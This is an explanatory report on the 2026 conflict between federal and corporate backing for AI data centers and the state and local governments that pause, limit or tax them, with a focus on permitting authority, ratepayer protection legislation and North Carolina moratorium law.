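# Federal Support for AI Data Centers and State and Local Resistance in 2026

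## Who decides whether a data center is built

A data center is a building or group of buildings housing computer servers that store and process data. The largest new ones mostly serve artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026, the Trump administration and the big technology companies wanted them built quickly, while counties, cities and states, some run by Republicans and some by Democrats, paused projects, moved to limit the power and water they could use, and withdrew tax breaks. The federal government is among the strongest backers of construction, but it issues few of the permits a data center needs.

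In *Out Of Synch*, a May 18 client note from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, Marini (2026) observed that federal and large corporate interests had increasingly aligned behind data centers, while state lawmakers were proposing moratoriums (temporary halts), limits on resources and bans on tax benefits. Marini cited three bills: North Carolina's HB 1063, which would limit data centers' use of power and water; Maine's LD 307, a moratorium that Governor Janet Mills vetoed; and Maine's LD 713, which ended some state tax incentives for new data centers. Only LD 713 had become law. Although the note's subtitle refers to opposition "at the local level", all three examples come from state legislatures. Marini was writing for developers and advised them to win over neighbors early, so the note is best read as a warning about risk.

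*Federal AI Data Center Policy Meets Resistance from State Lawmakers* (Scarboro and Miller, 2026), written in April for MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, starts from the limits of federal law. President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity demand, and it leaves zoning, state permits and utility regulation alone. Many state bills would impose reporting duties on facilities as small as 10 MW. After New York paused large projects in July, the law firm ArentFox Schiff argued in *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition* that a developer can hold every land-use permit and still fail for lack of power, water or transmission capacity. This adds the queue for a grid connection to the obstacles Marini emphasizes, the legislature and the neighbors. A long delay in that queue can end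 a project that nobody has formally refused.

### What a data center needs

AI work relies heavily on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, reports in *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) that an advanced GPU can draw a maximum of 350 to 700 watts and may run near that maximum for long periods while training a model. All of that power becomes heat. Computing equipment uses roughly half of a data center's electricity, and cooling uses most of the rest. Industry analysts call a site "hyperscale" if it has at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, though some cover a million square feet or more.

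According to the same report, 100 MW is enough to supply about 80,000 US households. A constant 100 MW provides 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, and the average household uses about 10.6 megawatt-hours. A data center running below its full rating would use as much electricity as a smaller number of homes. Nationally, data centers used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects a share of 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

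Besides land, a developer needs a very large and steady supply of power. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) explains that most developers prefer to buy it from the local utility. But new power plants and lines typically take several years longer to build than a data center. Developers also install backup generators, often diesel, to power the site during an outage. Many cooling systems evaporate water. Air-cooled chillers avoid that but use more electricity, so a design that eases a town's worry about its water supply adds to the load on its grid.

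### How the powers are divided

Three levels of government share the approvals, roughly as follows:

| Level | What it controls | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| City, town or county | Zoning, site plans and building permits; often the water and sewer connection | Delegation by the state |
| State | Retail electricity service, siting of power plants and most power lines, water rights, state taxes, most air permits | The state's own authority; for air permits, also plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency approves |
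| Federal government | Wholesale power and interstate transmission, interstate gas pipelines, nuclear and hydropower licenses, most permits to fill wetlands, federal land | The Constitution and acts of Congress |

Local power is the most visible of the three and the least secure. Towns and counties can restrict or ban data centers by ordinance, but only as state law allows, and a state can take that power back, as West Virginia has done. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a recent law there that forbids counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centers "in any way". A county board in West Virginia may face the same angry residents as one in New York but have no lawful way to act on their complaints.

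The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale sales and interstate transmission, while states keep authority over retail sales, local distribution and the duty of utilities to serve customers in their territories. A data center is a retail customer, so most of its dealings over power fall under state authority.

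In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for serving large electricity users or propose better ones. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* notes that the commission had never before asserted jurisdiction over the connection of retail customers. According to the Troutman Energy Report (2026), FERC declared exclusive authority over transmission service on behalf of large users but declined to address how much further its authority extends. It also found that states would continue to regulate the terms of retail sales, who may sell, and the siting and construction of the large projects. The orders do not cover most of Texas, whose separate grid lies outside FERC's authority, or the Southeast, which has no regional operator of this kind.

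Water is more firmly a state matter. Congress has generally deferred to the states on allocating water within their borders, and a 1958 federal statute recognizes their primary responsibility for developing supplies. In practice, a local utility often decides whether to supply a data center. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) cites an estimate that public water systems supply 97% of the water that data centers use on site.

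### One 300 MW project, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300 MW data center on 120 acres of farmland outside a small town, with power from the local utility and water from the town. At full load, it would use as much electricity as about 240,000 households. The Rockefeller Institute of Government describes a proposal with the same capacity and acreage in Lysander, New York.

A developer first needs land where a data center is allowed, and no federal agency has a vote at this step. If the land is zoned for farming, the developer needs the town board to rezone it or grant a special permit. If the board refuses, the project can't be built there. The board can also temporarily decline to consider the application. In Lysander, more than 350 residents came to a board meeting on May 7, 2026 to oppose the proposal, and the board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium on new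 data centers.

The developer next needs a power connection. A load of several hundred megawatts usually connects to the high-voltage transmission system, and the utility or transmission provider studies whether the grid can carry it. The grid can do so for most hours of the year, but it may fall short in the few hottest and coldest hours, when demand peaks. If the study finds that risk, the developer waits for new plants or lines. A utility with a duty to serve usually does not refuse a connection, but a wait of several years can have the same effect. The developer may shorten the wait by agreeing to cut demand in peak hours. The state utility commission sets the rates and terms of service, and it can put very large customers in a separate class. It does not control zoning, but it can make the project much more expensive.

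A developer cannot avoid the queue by signing a contract with a distant solar farm or nuclear plant, because the electricity still arrives over the grid. Building a gas plant on the site might avoid it, but the plant needs its own approvals, which the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) sets out. The state decides on the siting of the plant, and a state or local agency usually issues its air permit, with a heavier review if the plant's potential emissions exceed federal thresholds. A new pipeline within the state needs state approval, while a connection that forms part of the interstate system needs a certificate from FERC, which would give a federal agency a veto it did not have before. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which a quarter of planned data center capacity was meant to use its own power, but only about 2% of that announced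 supply was running by mid-2026.

A data center that runs on grid power still needs an air permit for its backup generators. The Clean Air Act is a federal law, but state or local agencies issue most permits under it. They generally treat generators that run only in emergencies as minor sources of pollution. Virginia, which had more than 660 data centers in late 2025, listed 184 minor-source preconstruction permits for them, the vast majority for diesel backup engines. These permits are routine unless a state decides otherwise. New York's pause in July 2026 worked through state environmental permits, which shows that a governor can hold up data centers with an approval that few people had noticed.

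The International Energy Agency estimates that a 100 MW data center directly consumes about as much water per day as 2,600 households. At that rate, a 300 MW data center would use as much as 7,800 households, which is a lot for a small town, though the actual figure depends on the climate and the cooling system. Many states require a public water system to serve customers in its area if it has the capacity and the water rights, and some allow it to decline particular uses. Whether the town's water department can stop the project therefore depends on the state. If the developer drills wells instead, the state may require a permit, which it can refuse to grant.

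If part of the site is a wetland, the developer needs a Clean Water Act permit to fill it. In most states, the US Army Corps of Engineers issues this permit and can refuse it. The state can also block the permit by refusing to certify that the discharge will meet water quality rules. Developers can often avoid needing the permit by moving the buildings, and faster federal permitting does little for those projects.

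Taxes differ from all of these because a developer can build without an exemption. Thirty-eight states offer some tax incentive for data centers, according to The Regulatory Review. If a legislature withdraws its incentive, the 300 MW project costs more, and the developer may build in a neighboring state instead.

A developer can bypass the town board with federal approval alone only by building on federal land. The agency in charge of the land must authorize the project, and the Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress full power over such land. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers in July 2025. This option does not help a developer who has already bought 120 acres of farmland.

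### Political support and legal authority

An official can support a data center by praising it, subsidizing it or pressing others to approve it, but has authority over it only if the office can block it or require others to let it go ahead. The Trump administration has given data centers a great deal of support but has much less authority over them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Spotlight PA (2026) that the administration had failed to speed up permitting because most of the permits are local. The 300 MW example suggests that states have authority too, since they control the air permit, the terms of electricity service and much of the water.

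GlobeSt (2026), a real estate news site, reported that Microsoft's October 2025 securities filing listed "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" among its operational risks, and noted that these could delay construction even with state and federal support. Microsoft would have little reason to warn shareholders about local opposition if the federal government could easily overrule it.

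Residents who oppose a data center also have no power to refuse a permit, however many of them attend a hearing. They need a board, an agency or a court to act for them. In spring 2026, the county commission in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center project despite local protests. The law firm ArentFox Schiff still warns developers against dismissing such protests, because objections that begin as discomfort can later support a moratorium, a new ordinance or a lawsuit.

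The division of authority could also change. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell told Bloomberg Law in June that the country would ultimately build data centers: "It's too important" (quoted in Bracewell, 2026). On this view, the federal government may eventually try to override local bans, as it has in fights over gas pipelines. Congress probably has legal grounds to try. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service legal report of September 3, 2026, Congress could regulate the siting and construction of data centers directly under its power over interstate commerce. No court has ruled on whether data centers fall within that power. Even if they do, Congress may not order state officials to carry out its policy, so it would have to override the state and local rules itself.

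## What federal and corporate support consists of

None of the main federal measures of 2025 and 2026 orders a town or county to accept a data center. The Trump administration has instead tried to shorten federal reviews, offered land and money, pressed grid operators to connect large customers, and collected promises from companies to pay for their own power. Most of these measures bind only federal agencies or volunteers:

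| Measure | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody outside the executive branch | Guides federal agencies |
| Permitting order, July 2025 | Federal agencies | Leaves zoning and state permits alone |
| Federal sites | The agency that owns the land and the developer that leases it | Four Energy Department sites chosen in 2025 |
| FERC orders on large electricity users, June 2026 | Six regional grid operators | Operators must defend or revise their rules |
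| Ratepayer Protection Pledge, March 2026 | Companies, utilities and governors that sign, as a voluntary promise | More than 300 signers by September |
| Federal Ratepayer Protection Act | State utility regulators, who would have to consider a rule | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |

### Permits, money and land

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. One of its three parts covers infrastructure and recommends lighter environmental reviews, a nationwide wetland permit for data centers, wider use of federal land and a larger grid. The plan has no legal force of its own. Its only threat to the states is a recommendation that agencies consider a state's AI regulations when they award discretionary AI funds. A zoning rule on large buildings is not obviously an AI regulation, so this recommendation poses little risk to a county with a moratorium.

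President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on the same day, which turned much of the infrastructure part into instructions. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) explains that a project below the order's 100 MW threshold can still qualify if it involves an investment above $500 million, is relevant to national security or receives a special designation. Chip factories and the energy infrastructure behind data centers can also qualify, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The 300 MW project on farmland outside a small town would easily qualify, but the order doesn't cover most of the approvals it needs.

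The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. Trump told agencies to make more use of "categorical exclusions", classes of action that need no detailed study, and to presume that a loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger the requirement. These changes could save a lot of time for developers who need a federal permit, loan or site, but those building on private land with private money may never have needed a review.

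The order also directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise its rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. In September 2025, the agency announced a plan to let developers start building the non-emitting parts of a site before they have a major air permit. The plan mostly helps projects with their own large gas plants, since backup generators alone seldom require a major permit.

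The order offers financial support as well as faster permitting. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* lists loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (commitments to buy a project's output in advance). A president cannot create a tax break or appropriate funds by order, so agencies must use programs that Congress has already authorized. The Department of Energy used one in November 2025 to lend the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power. Low-cost loans reduce the cost of projects with local approval but don't help a project overcome a town's refusal.

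Akin's *Accelerating Federal Permitting Of Data Center Infrastructure (Trump EO Tracker)* (2025) also lists wider access to federal land, the only way to avoid needing a town board's approval, among the order's aims. The four sites the Energy Department chose are Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Part of the appeal of Oak Ridge and Paducah is that they once had uranium enrichment plants that used enormous amounts of electricity. A developer who leases one of these sites still has to finance the buildings, arrange power and usually get a state air permit.

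### Connecting to the grid

Developers need power as well as faster permits. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to begin work on a rule for connecting users of more than 20 MW to interstate transmission lines. FERC issued six orders to regional grid operators in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) describes them as "show cause orders", which leave FERC to decide whether each operator's answer is good enough. The orders bind the operators but do not by themselves connect any users, and even a better rule would depend on enough power being generated.

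Some Democrats also want FERC to act. In May, a month before the orders, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require FERC to issue a final rule on connecting large loads.

The White House has had less success with PJM Interconnection, the country's largest grid operator, which covers 13 states from Virginia to Illinois. The administration and all 13 governors signed a statement of principles for PJM. In July, the White House complained that PJM had not carried out the principles, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026). A White House spokeswoman said the administration "strongly advises" PJM to do so "before it is too late". An order to change PJM's rules would have to come from FERC.

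### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Many residents fear that a data center will raise their electricity bills. The administration's main answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed on March 4, 2026. A company that signs the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) makes five commitments:

- to build, bring or buy new power supply for its data centers and pay the full cost;
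- to pay for all the new lines and grid upgrades they need;
- to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay them whether or not it uses the power;
- to hire and train local workers;
- to coordinate with grid operators and, whenever possible, make its backup generators available in a shortage.

The promise to pay for unused power deals with the risk that a data center closes early. Suppose a utility spends $900 million on a power plant and lines for the 300 MW project and plans to recover $30 million a year for 30 years, ignoring interest. If the data center closes after ten years, the utility will still have $600 million to recover and will want to collect it from its other ratepayers. Charging other ratepayers for equipment built for a data center is called cost-shifting.

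The pledge would prevent this if companies kept it, but it has no auditor, deadline or penalty. Trump's proclamation of the same day, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), says that the commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States" and that seven companies have accepted them. The proclamation gives households no way to enforce them. The companies also can't deliver the separate rates on their own, because a state commission usually has to approve what a utility charges.

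In July Trump extended the pledge to utilities and governors. By the White House's count on July 23, 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies had signed, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers, according to Boak and Daly. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports somewhat higher numbers from a White House release, along with the White House's claim that the pledge covers 80% of all power delivered to US homes and businesses. That figure is the share of power the signers deliver and doesn't measure how much money the pledge has saved. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, according to Guillén's *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (2026).

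Trump predicted that electricity bills would "actually come down" because companies would generate more power than they need and put the rest into the grid. Boak and Daly contrast this with an estimate by the consulting firm ICF that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. A company could keep every commitment and still contribute to that increase if its data center opens before its new power plant. Until the plant opens, the data center draws on existing supply, and the extra demand can raise the wholesale price for everyone.

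For some signers the pledge seems to have changed little. In the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), Vincent Sorgi, chief executive of the utility PPL, called the pledge's principles "consistent with our approach" and described PPL as an early mover on new rate classes. Accepting a law that enforces their promises would be a harder test for signers. Matthew Freedman of the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that the same companies were opposing state efforts "to force them to deliver on their promises". Freedman is an advocate, and a company can object to the details of a bill without meaning to break its word, but customers have no protection if it does break it.

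### The federal Ratepayer Protection Act

On September 16, 2026, the House voted 417 to 3 to write part of the pledge into law. The Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, would add a standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978.

Under the standard in the committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), a utility should design its rates so that a large data center pays "the full, incremental cost" of any power plant, line or other upgrade it makes necessary, even if the data center leaves early. The utility should also obtain financial assurances or contributions before building. In the example above, the incremental cost is the whole $900 million. If the utility instead averaged the expense over all its customers, the data center would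 pay only part of it. The standard applies only to data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 MW at one site that request or sign a power contract after the bill becomes law.

State regulators would have to "consider" this standard, which under the 1978 act means giving public notice, holding a hearing and issuing a written decision based on the evidence, but they could decide against adopting it. They would have one year to begin and two years to finish. The committee version exempts any state that has already adopted a comparable standard, held a proceeding on one, or put one to a vote in its legislature. On a plain reading, this exemption would cover a state whose legislature had voted such a standard down.

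The verb "consider" is mild because Congress may not command state officials. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), however, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make state utility regulators consider federal standards. Congress could impose a stronger requirement by placing the duty on companies instead. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a bill in the summer that would do this by requiring AI companies and other large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need in exchange for reliable transmission service.

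Heinrich also blocked the House bill on September 17, objecting when Senator Jon Husted asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Husted, an Ohio Republican, has a similar bill of his own. On September 30, a motion to take up the House bill failed 57 to 43, short of the 60 votes it needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) names the four Democrats who voted for the motion: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Unless the Senate returns to the bill, it expires with this Congress in January 2027.

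Majority Leader John Thune accused the Democrats of wanting to deny Republicans a win in an election year. Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to make data centers cover their own costs "by law". Both were probably partly right. Husted was in a difficult race, and *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Punchbowl News report that Democrats had to choose between looking bad and handing him a victory. But Schumer was right about the bill, since a state could have held its hearing and changed nothing.

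The lost bill would probably have had a modest effect. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected it to "largely reinforce" a change already under way, as more states create special rates for large users. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, took much the same view. The bill would have mattered most in states that had done nothing, where a hearing would have given consumer groups a chance to make their case and required the state commission to explain a refusal.

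The episode shows that Congress is less uniformly supportive of data centers than the White House. Its most successful bill on the subject would have raised developers' costs, and the senators who stopped it complained that it was too weak. Republicans in close races pushed their leaders to hold the House vote, according to *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026). Majority Leader Steve Scalise praised data centers in the debate but added, "Let locals make the choice". The bill's sponsors did not oppose construction, though. Evans told the House that the country needed the data centers to compete with China, and that families should not have to pay for them.

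### What companies spend and what they lobby for

The companies pay for most of the construction. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion in capital spending that year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. Companies revise these plans every quarter, and not all of the money goes into data centers or stays in the US. Even so, the planned spending far exceeds the $1 billion that the Energy Department lent for Three Mile Island. Spending this much gives a company bargaining power with a small town, but no legal right to build there.

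The industry also lobbies, partly through the Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Davidson and Portuondo (2026), in *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes*, reported that Google and Microsoft had backed the federal Ratepayer Protection Act, which at first could apply to any project with a peak demand of 100 MW or more. In July committee leaders narrowed the bill to data centers. Davidson (2026), in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*, reported that the American Iron and Steel Institute and other groups of large power users then dropped their objections, while the data center industry opposed the changes.

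The industry's complaint has some merit. A steel mill that needs a new 300 MW connection costs a utility about as much as a data center of that size, and if customers should pay for the upgrades they cause, the rule should cover both. The committee singled out data centers at least partly for political reasons, because voters were angry about them. It approved the narrower bill 52 to 0, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). The industry evidently has limited influence in Congress when electricity bills are the issue.

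Companies also use their promises in local debates. In *Tech Signs the White House’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, NetChoice, another technology trade group, told "local communities evaluating data center investments" that the companies building the infrastructure would also take responsibility for powering it. A county board can repeat this to its residents, but it needs a contract with the developer or a state rule if it wants a commitment it can enforce.

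### Trump's appeals to communities

Trump has argued for data centers in person and with increasing bluntness. "You have to convince your community," he told executives and governors at the July pledge event. "You can't fight it. You have to go with it." In mid-August he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" an AI plant or data center because of the jobs and taxes. Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026) observe in *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic* that nobody in a competitive midterm race was using that message. The Senate Republicans' campaign arm had warned that anger over data centers could cost the party a seat.

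On August 31 Trump went further, promising in a social media post that data centers would make communities "successful and rich" and warning that those which opposed them would end up "backwards and poor" (ABC News, *'Let Data Reign'*, 2026; Herrington, *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up 'Backwards'*, 2026). He wrote that if the country killed "the Golden Goose", they would have only themselves to blame. In a milder post on October 21, he urged technology companies and local governments to "make deals", which he said would benefit both (Raw Story, *Trump creates new problems for Republicans with overnight post on hot-button issue*, 2026).

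These appeals have no legal effect and may not persuade residents. A community's tax revenue depends partly on how much its state has given away in incentives, and a promise that the town will be rich doesn't address worries about wells or electricity bills. The advice to make deals is more practical, because a local government can ask for payments, noise limits or a water plan in return for its approval.

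### The argument from competition with China

Trump's August post also turned local opposition into a matter of national security: "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement" (as quoted by Griffing (2026), in *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers*). Two former senators, the Republican Saxby Chambliss and the Democrat Kent Conrad, made a longer case in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), where they call outright bans "an existential threat" to American competitiveness and national security. The argument needs three premises:

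1. A country's AI capability depends on its computing power.
2. That computing power should be on US soil.
3. Local delays reduce the national total by enough to help China.

The premise that more computing power makes AI more capable holds up reasonably well, though other things matter too. With more computing power, developers can train larger models and run more copies of them at once. The usual objection is that better methods can make up for fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost less than $6 million, which was very cheap for a model of its quality. It used Nvidia chips with reduced performance to comply with US export rules. But a developer with more chips can use the same methods and get more out of them, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that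 his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

In his March proclamation, Trump stated that large-scale data centers and AI must develop "here at home" so that Americans do not come to rely on foreign industries. A site in Ohio is harder for a foreign government to seize or cut off than one abroad, which is a reason to prefer US sites, particularly for military and intelligence work. But it doesn't show that every project has to be in the US. A data center in a friendly country can still belong to a US company and serve US customers, and in May 2025 the administration supported a plan for American companies to help build a very large AI campus in the United Arab Emirates. Data centers in the US also rely on foreign industry, since most of their advanced chips come from Taiwan.

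**Local delays.** This is the weakest of the three. The US starts well ahead. In mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the US had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Epoch's data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and the shares may have changed since, but the lead is fivefold, so the estimate could be off by a good deal and the US would still be ahead.

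Growth plans support the same conclusion. Chambliss and Conrad warn that China is preparing to double its data center capacity by 2030. *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (Jones, 2026) cites Berkeley Lab projections that US data centers' electricity use will rise from about 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 to between 521 and 843 in 2030, or 2.7 to 4.4 times as much. Local resistance would have to prevent about two-fifths of the increase in the lowest projection to bring US growth down to a doubling. This is only a rough indication of how much resistance the argument requires, because electricity use is not the same as capacity, the starting years may differ, and both figures include data centers that do no AI work.

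A local refusal rarely reduces national capacity by the project's full amount. When New York paused large data centers in July, Trump wrote that Alabama, Florida, Texas, Arizona and other states wanted the companies, and in August he said there were "plenty of other places" that did. If that is true, the community loses the investment, but the country only has to wait somewhat longer for the capacity. Chambliss and Conrad concede that a ban "does not stop AI from being built", which makes it hard for them to argue that losing a local project endangers the nation.

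A town that refuses a data center can reasonably assume that another will take it, but if enough towns do this, developers could run out of places with land, water and a strong grid connection. The delays would fall on the projects that were closest to starting. Land may not be the scarcest input, though. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press in June that America's weakness was a lack of power generation. If he is right, the turbines, chips and construction crews for a rejected project may go to one somewhere else, and how much gets built nationally would depend more on how quickly utilities and developers can add power than on how many towns say yes.

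## Local moratoriums and bans

A local moratorium is an ordinance that stops a city, town or county from accepting, processing or approving applications for a particular kind of development until a set date. It applies to permits that the local government itself issues, so it can delay a data center only if the developer still needs one of them.

For the 300 MW project on farmland, the town board doesn't strictly need a moratorium, because it can refuse to rezone the land. A moratorium matters more where the zoning code already allows data centers "by right", meaning planning staff must approve any project that meets the written standards, without a board vote. Chatham County, North Carolina, allowed "data processing, hosting and related services" by right on heavy industrial land with public water and sewer, according to Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), a developer's lawsuit against the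 county. A pause was the quickest way for the commissioners to avoid having to approve a data center.

People often confuse a moratorium with four other obstacles:

| Measure | What happens to a new application | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Staff do not accept or process it | On a set date, or earlier if new rules are ready |
| Permanent ban | Staff reject it, because the code forbids the use | Only if the government repeals the ban |
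| Stricter zoning standard | It succeeds if the project meets new limits on, say, noise or distance from homes | No end date |
| End of by-right approval | A board holds a hearing and may refuse it or attach conditions | No end date |
| Utility's refusal to connect | The local government may approve it, but the project lacks power or water | When the utility has capacity or a regulator steps in |

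A developer can wait out a moratorium while keeping an option on the land, but a developer facing a ban has to win a repeal, sue or leave. Woodford County, Kentucky, chose a permanent ban, which needs no renewal and doesn't commit the county to a study. In some states, a ban is easier to challenge in court than a moratorium. Pennsylvania courts, for example, expect a municipality's zoning to allow every lawful use somewhere.

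### What a pause leaves alone

In Charlotte, North Carolina's largest city, existing data centers may keep running during the pause, and developers may finish projects that the city approved before the pause began on June 8, 2026, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The city could not easily have done otherwise. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*, the state's moratorium statute, a pause does not apply to the following unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety:

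- a project with a valid building permit;
- a project whose application for a special use permit the local government has accepted as complete;
- development in an approved "site-specific vesting plan", which protects a project from later rule changes;
- development on which the owner has already spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid approval;
- subdivision plats (maps dividing land into lots) that the government accepted for review before it called a hearing on the moratorium.

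*Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady 2023), written for the University of North Carolina's School of Government, explains that both the vesting plan and spending in reliance on an approval create vested rights. If the developer of the 300 MW project spends $10 million on grading and drainage after getting a valid permit, the project is probably exempt. Spending the same amount before getting any approval would not create vested rights, because the developer would have had no approval to rely on.

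A developer who has filed a complete application but fits none of these categories may have to wait. When the pause ends, however, North Carolina's "permit choice" rule lets the developer choose the old rules. The rules a county writes during its pause may therefore never apply to projects with applications already filed. In June, the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that both approved projects and those with complete applications could continue. By October, the city mentioned only approved projects.

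Small facilities are often exempt too. Durham County exempted projects under 100,000 square feet despite public opposition (Platt 2026, *Durham County Pauses Hyperscale Data Centers*). An exemption spares the server rooms of hospitals and universities, but Durham's limit is ten times the floor area at which industry analysts start to call a site hyperscale. At 200 watts per square foot, a building just under the limit would draw almost 20 MW.

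Because of these exemptions, a moratorium often comes too late to stop the project that prompted it. *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026) describes how activists in Charlotte knocked on doors in a neighborhood where American Tower Corporation was building a data center, then pressed the council until it unanimously adopted the moratorium. Since approved projects may continue, the neighbors who campaigned hardest probably gained the least. In October, officials in Lee County, North Carolina, told residents that no moratorium could stop a data center project there (Sandhills News, *Lee County says moratorium can't stop data center*, 2026).

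### How a North Carolina government adopts a pause

According to Thomae, dozens of North Carolina local governments adopted moratoriums in the first half of 2026. All of them had to follow the North Carolina General Assembly's *N.C. Gen. Stat. § 160D-601*. For a moratorium of more than 60 days, the governing board must hold a public hearing and advertise it in a local newspaper once a week for two weeks, with the first notice 10 to 25 days ahead. A shorter moratorium requires only one notice seven days ahead, and the board can skip that notice if there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety.

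The notice gives the public a chance to comment, but it also alerts developers, who then have at least ten days to file complete applications and secure the right to choose the old rules. A board that wants its new rules to apply widely therefore has a reason to act quickly and disclose little beforehand, which is roughly what Eco TIP accuses Chatham County of doing.

The ordinance itself must contain four statements when the board adopts it:

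1. the problem that makes the moratorium necessary, the alternatives that the board considered, and why they were inadequate;
2. the approvals that the moratorium suspends, and how suspending them will help;
3. an end date, and why the board needs that long;
4. the work that the government will do in the meantime, with a schedule.

The statute sets no maximum length for a moratorium, but the duration must be reasonable and no longer than the government needs to correct the problem. To extend a moratorium, the board must have taken all the "reasonable and feasible steps" it promised the first time and must point to new facts or conditions that justify more time. Anyone harmed by the moratorium can ask a court to block it. The court must expedite the case, and the local government has to prove that it followed the required procedure.

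Charlotte's original pause fits this outline closely. The council wanted time to assess infrastructure capacity, noise and other environmental concerns. It set the pause to end on November 5, 2026, 150 days after adoption. Staff would spend the first 75 days studying the effects of data centers and the rules other places had adopted, and the last 75 proposing any necessary changes to the city code and taking them to a hearing and a vote.

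On September 14, about three weeks into the second phase, city staff briefed the council on a possible extension. On October 26 the council extended the pause until no later than October 18, 2027. With the extension, the halt could last 497 days in total, more than three times as long as the council first said it needed.

The city has done much of what it promised. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, wrote a report for the city on the effects of data centers, and the city gathered advice through a task force and public sessions. But the second phase was supposed to produce any needed code changes, and the city now plans to hire a consultant to help write them. A developer could argue that the council gave itself more time for work it had already scheduled. The city could reply that it found problems during its study that it had not foreseen, which would be a stronger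 justification than running late.

### How long, and for whom

Other North Carolina governments chose different terms:

| Government | Length | Ends | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham County | 12 months | February 2027 | Also covers cryptocurrency mining |
| Durham County | 9 months | May 2027 | Exempts projects under 100,000 square feet |
| Davie County | One year | Mid-2027 | Unanimous vote |
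| Chowan County | One year | November 2027 | 3–2 vote |
| Cary | 18 months | Early 2028 | A town, so a county pause would not cover it |

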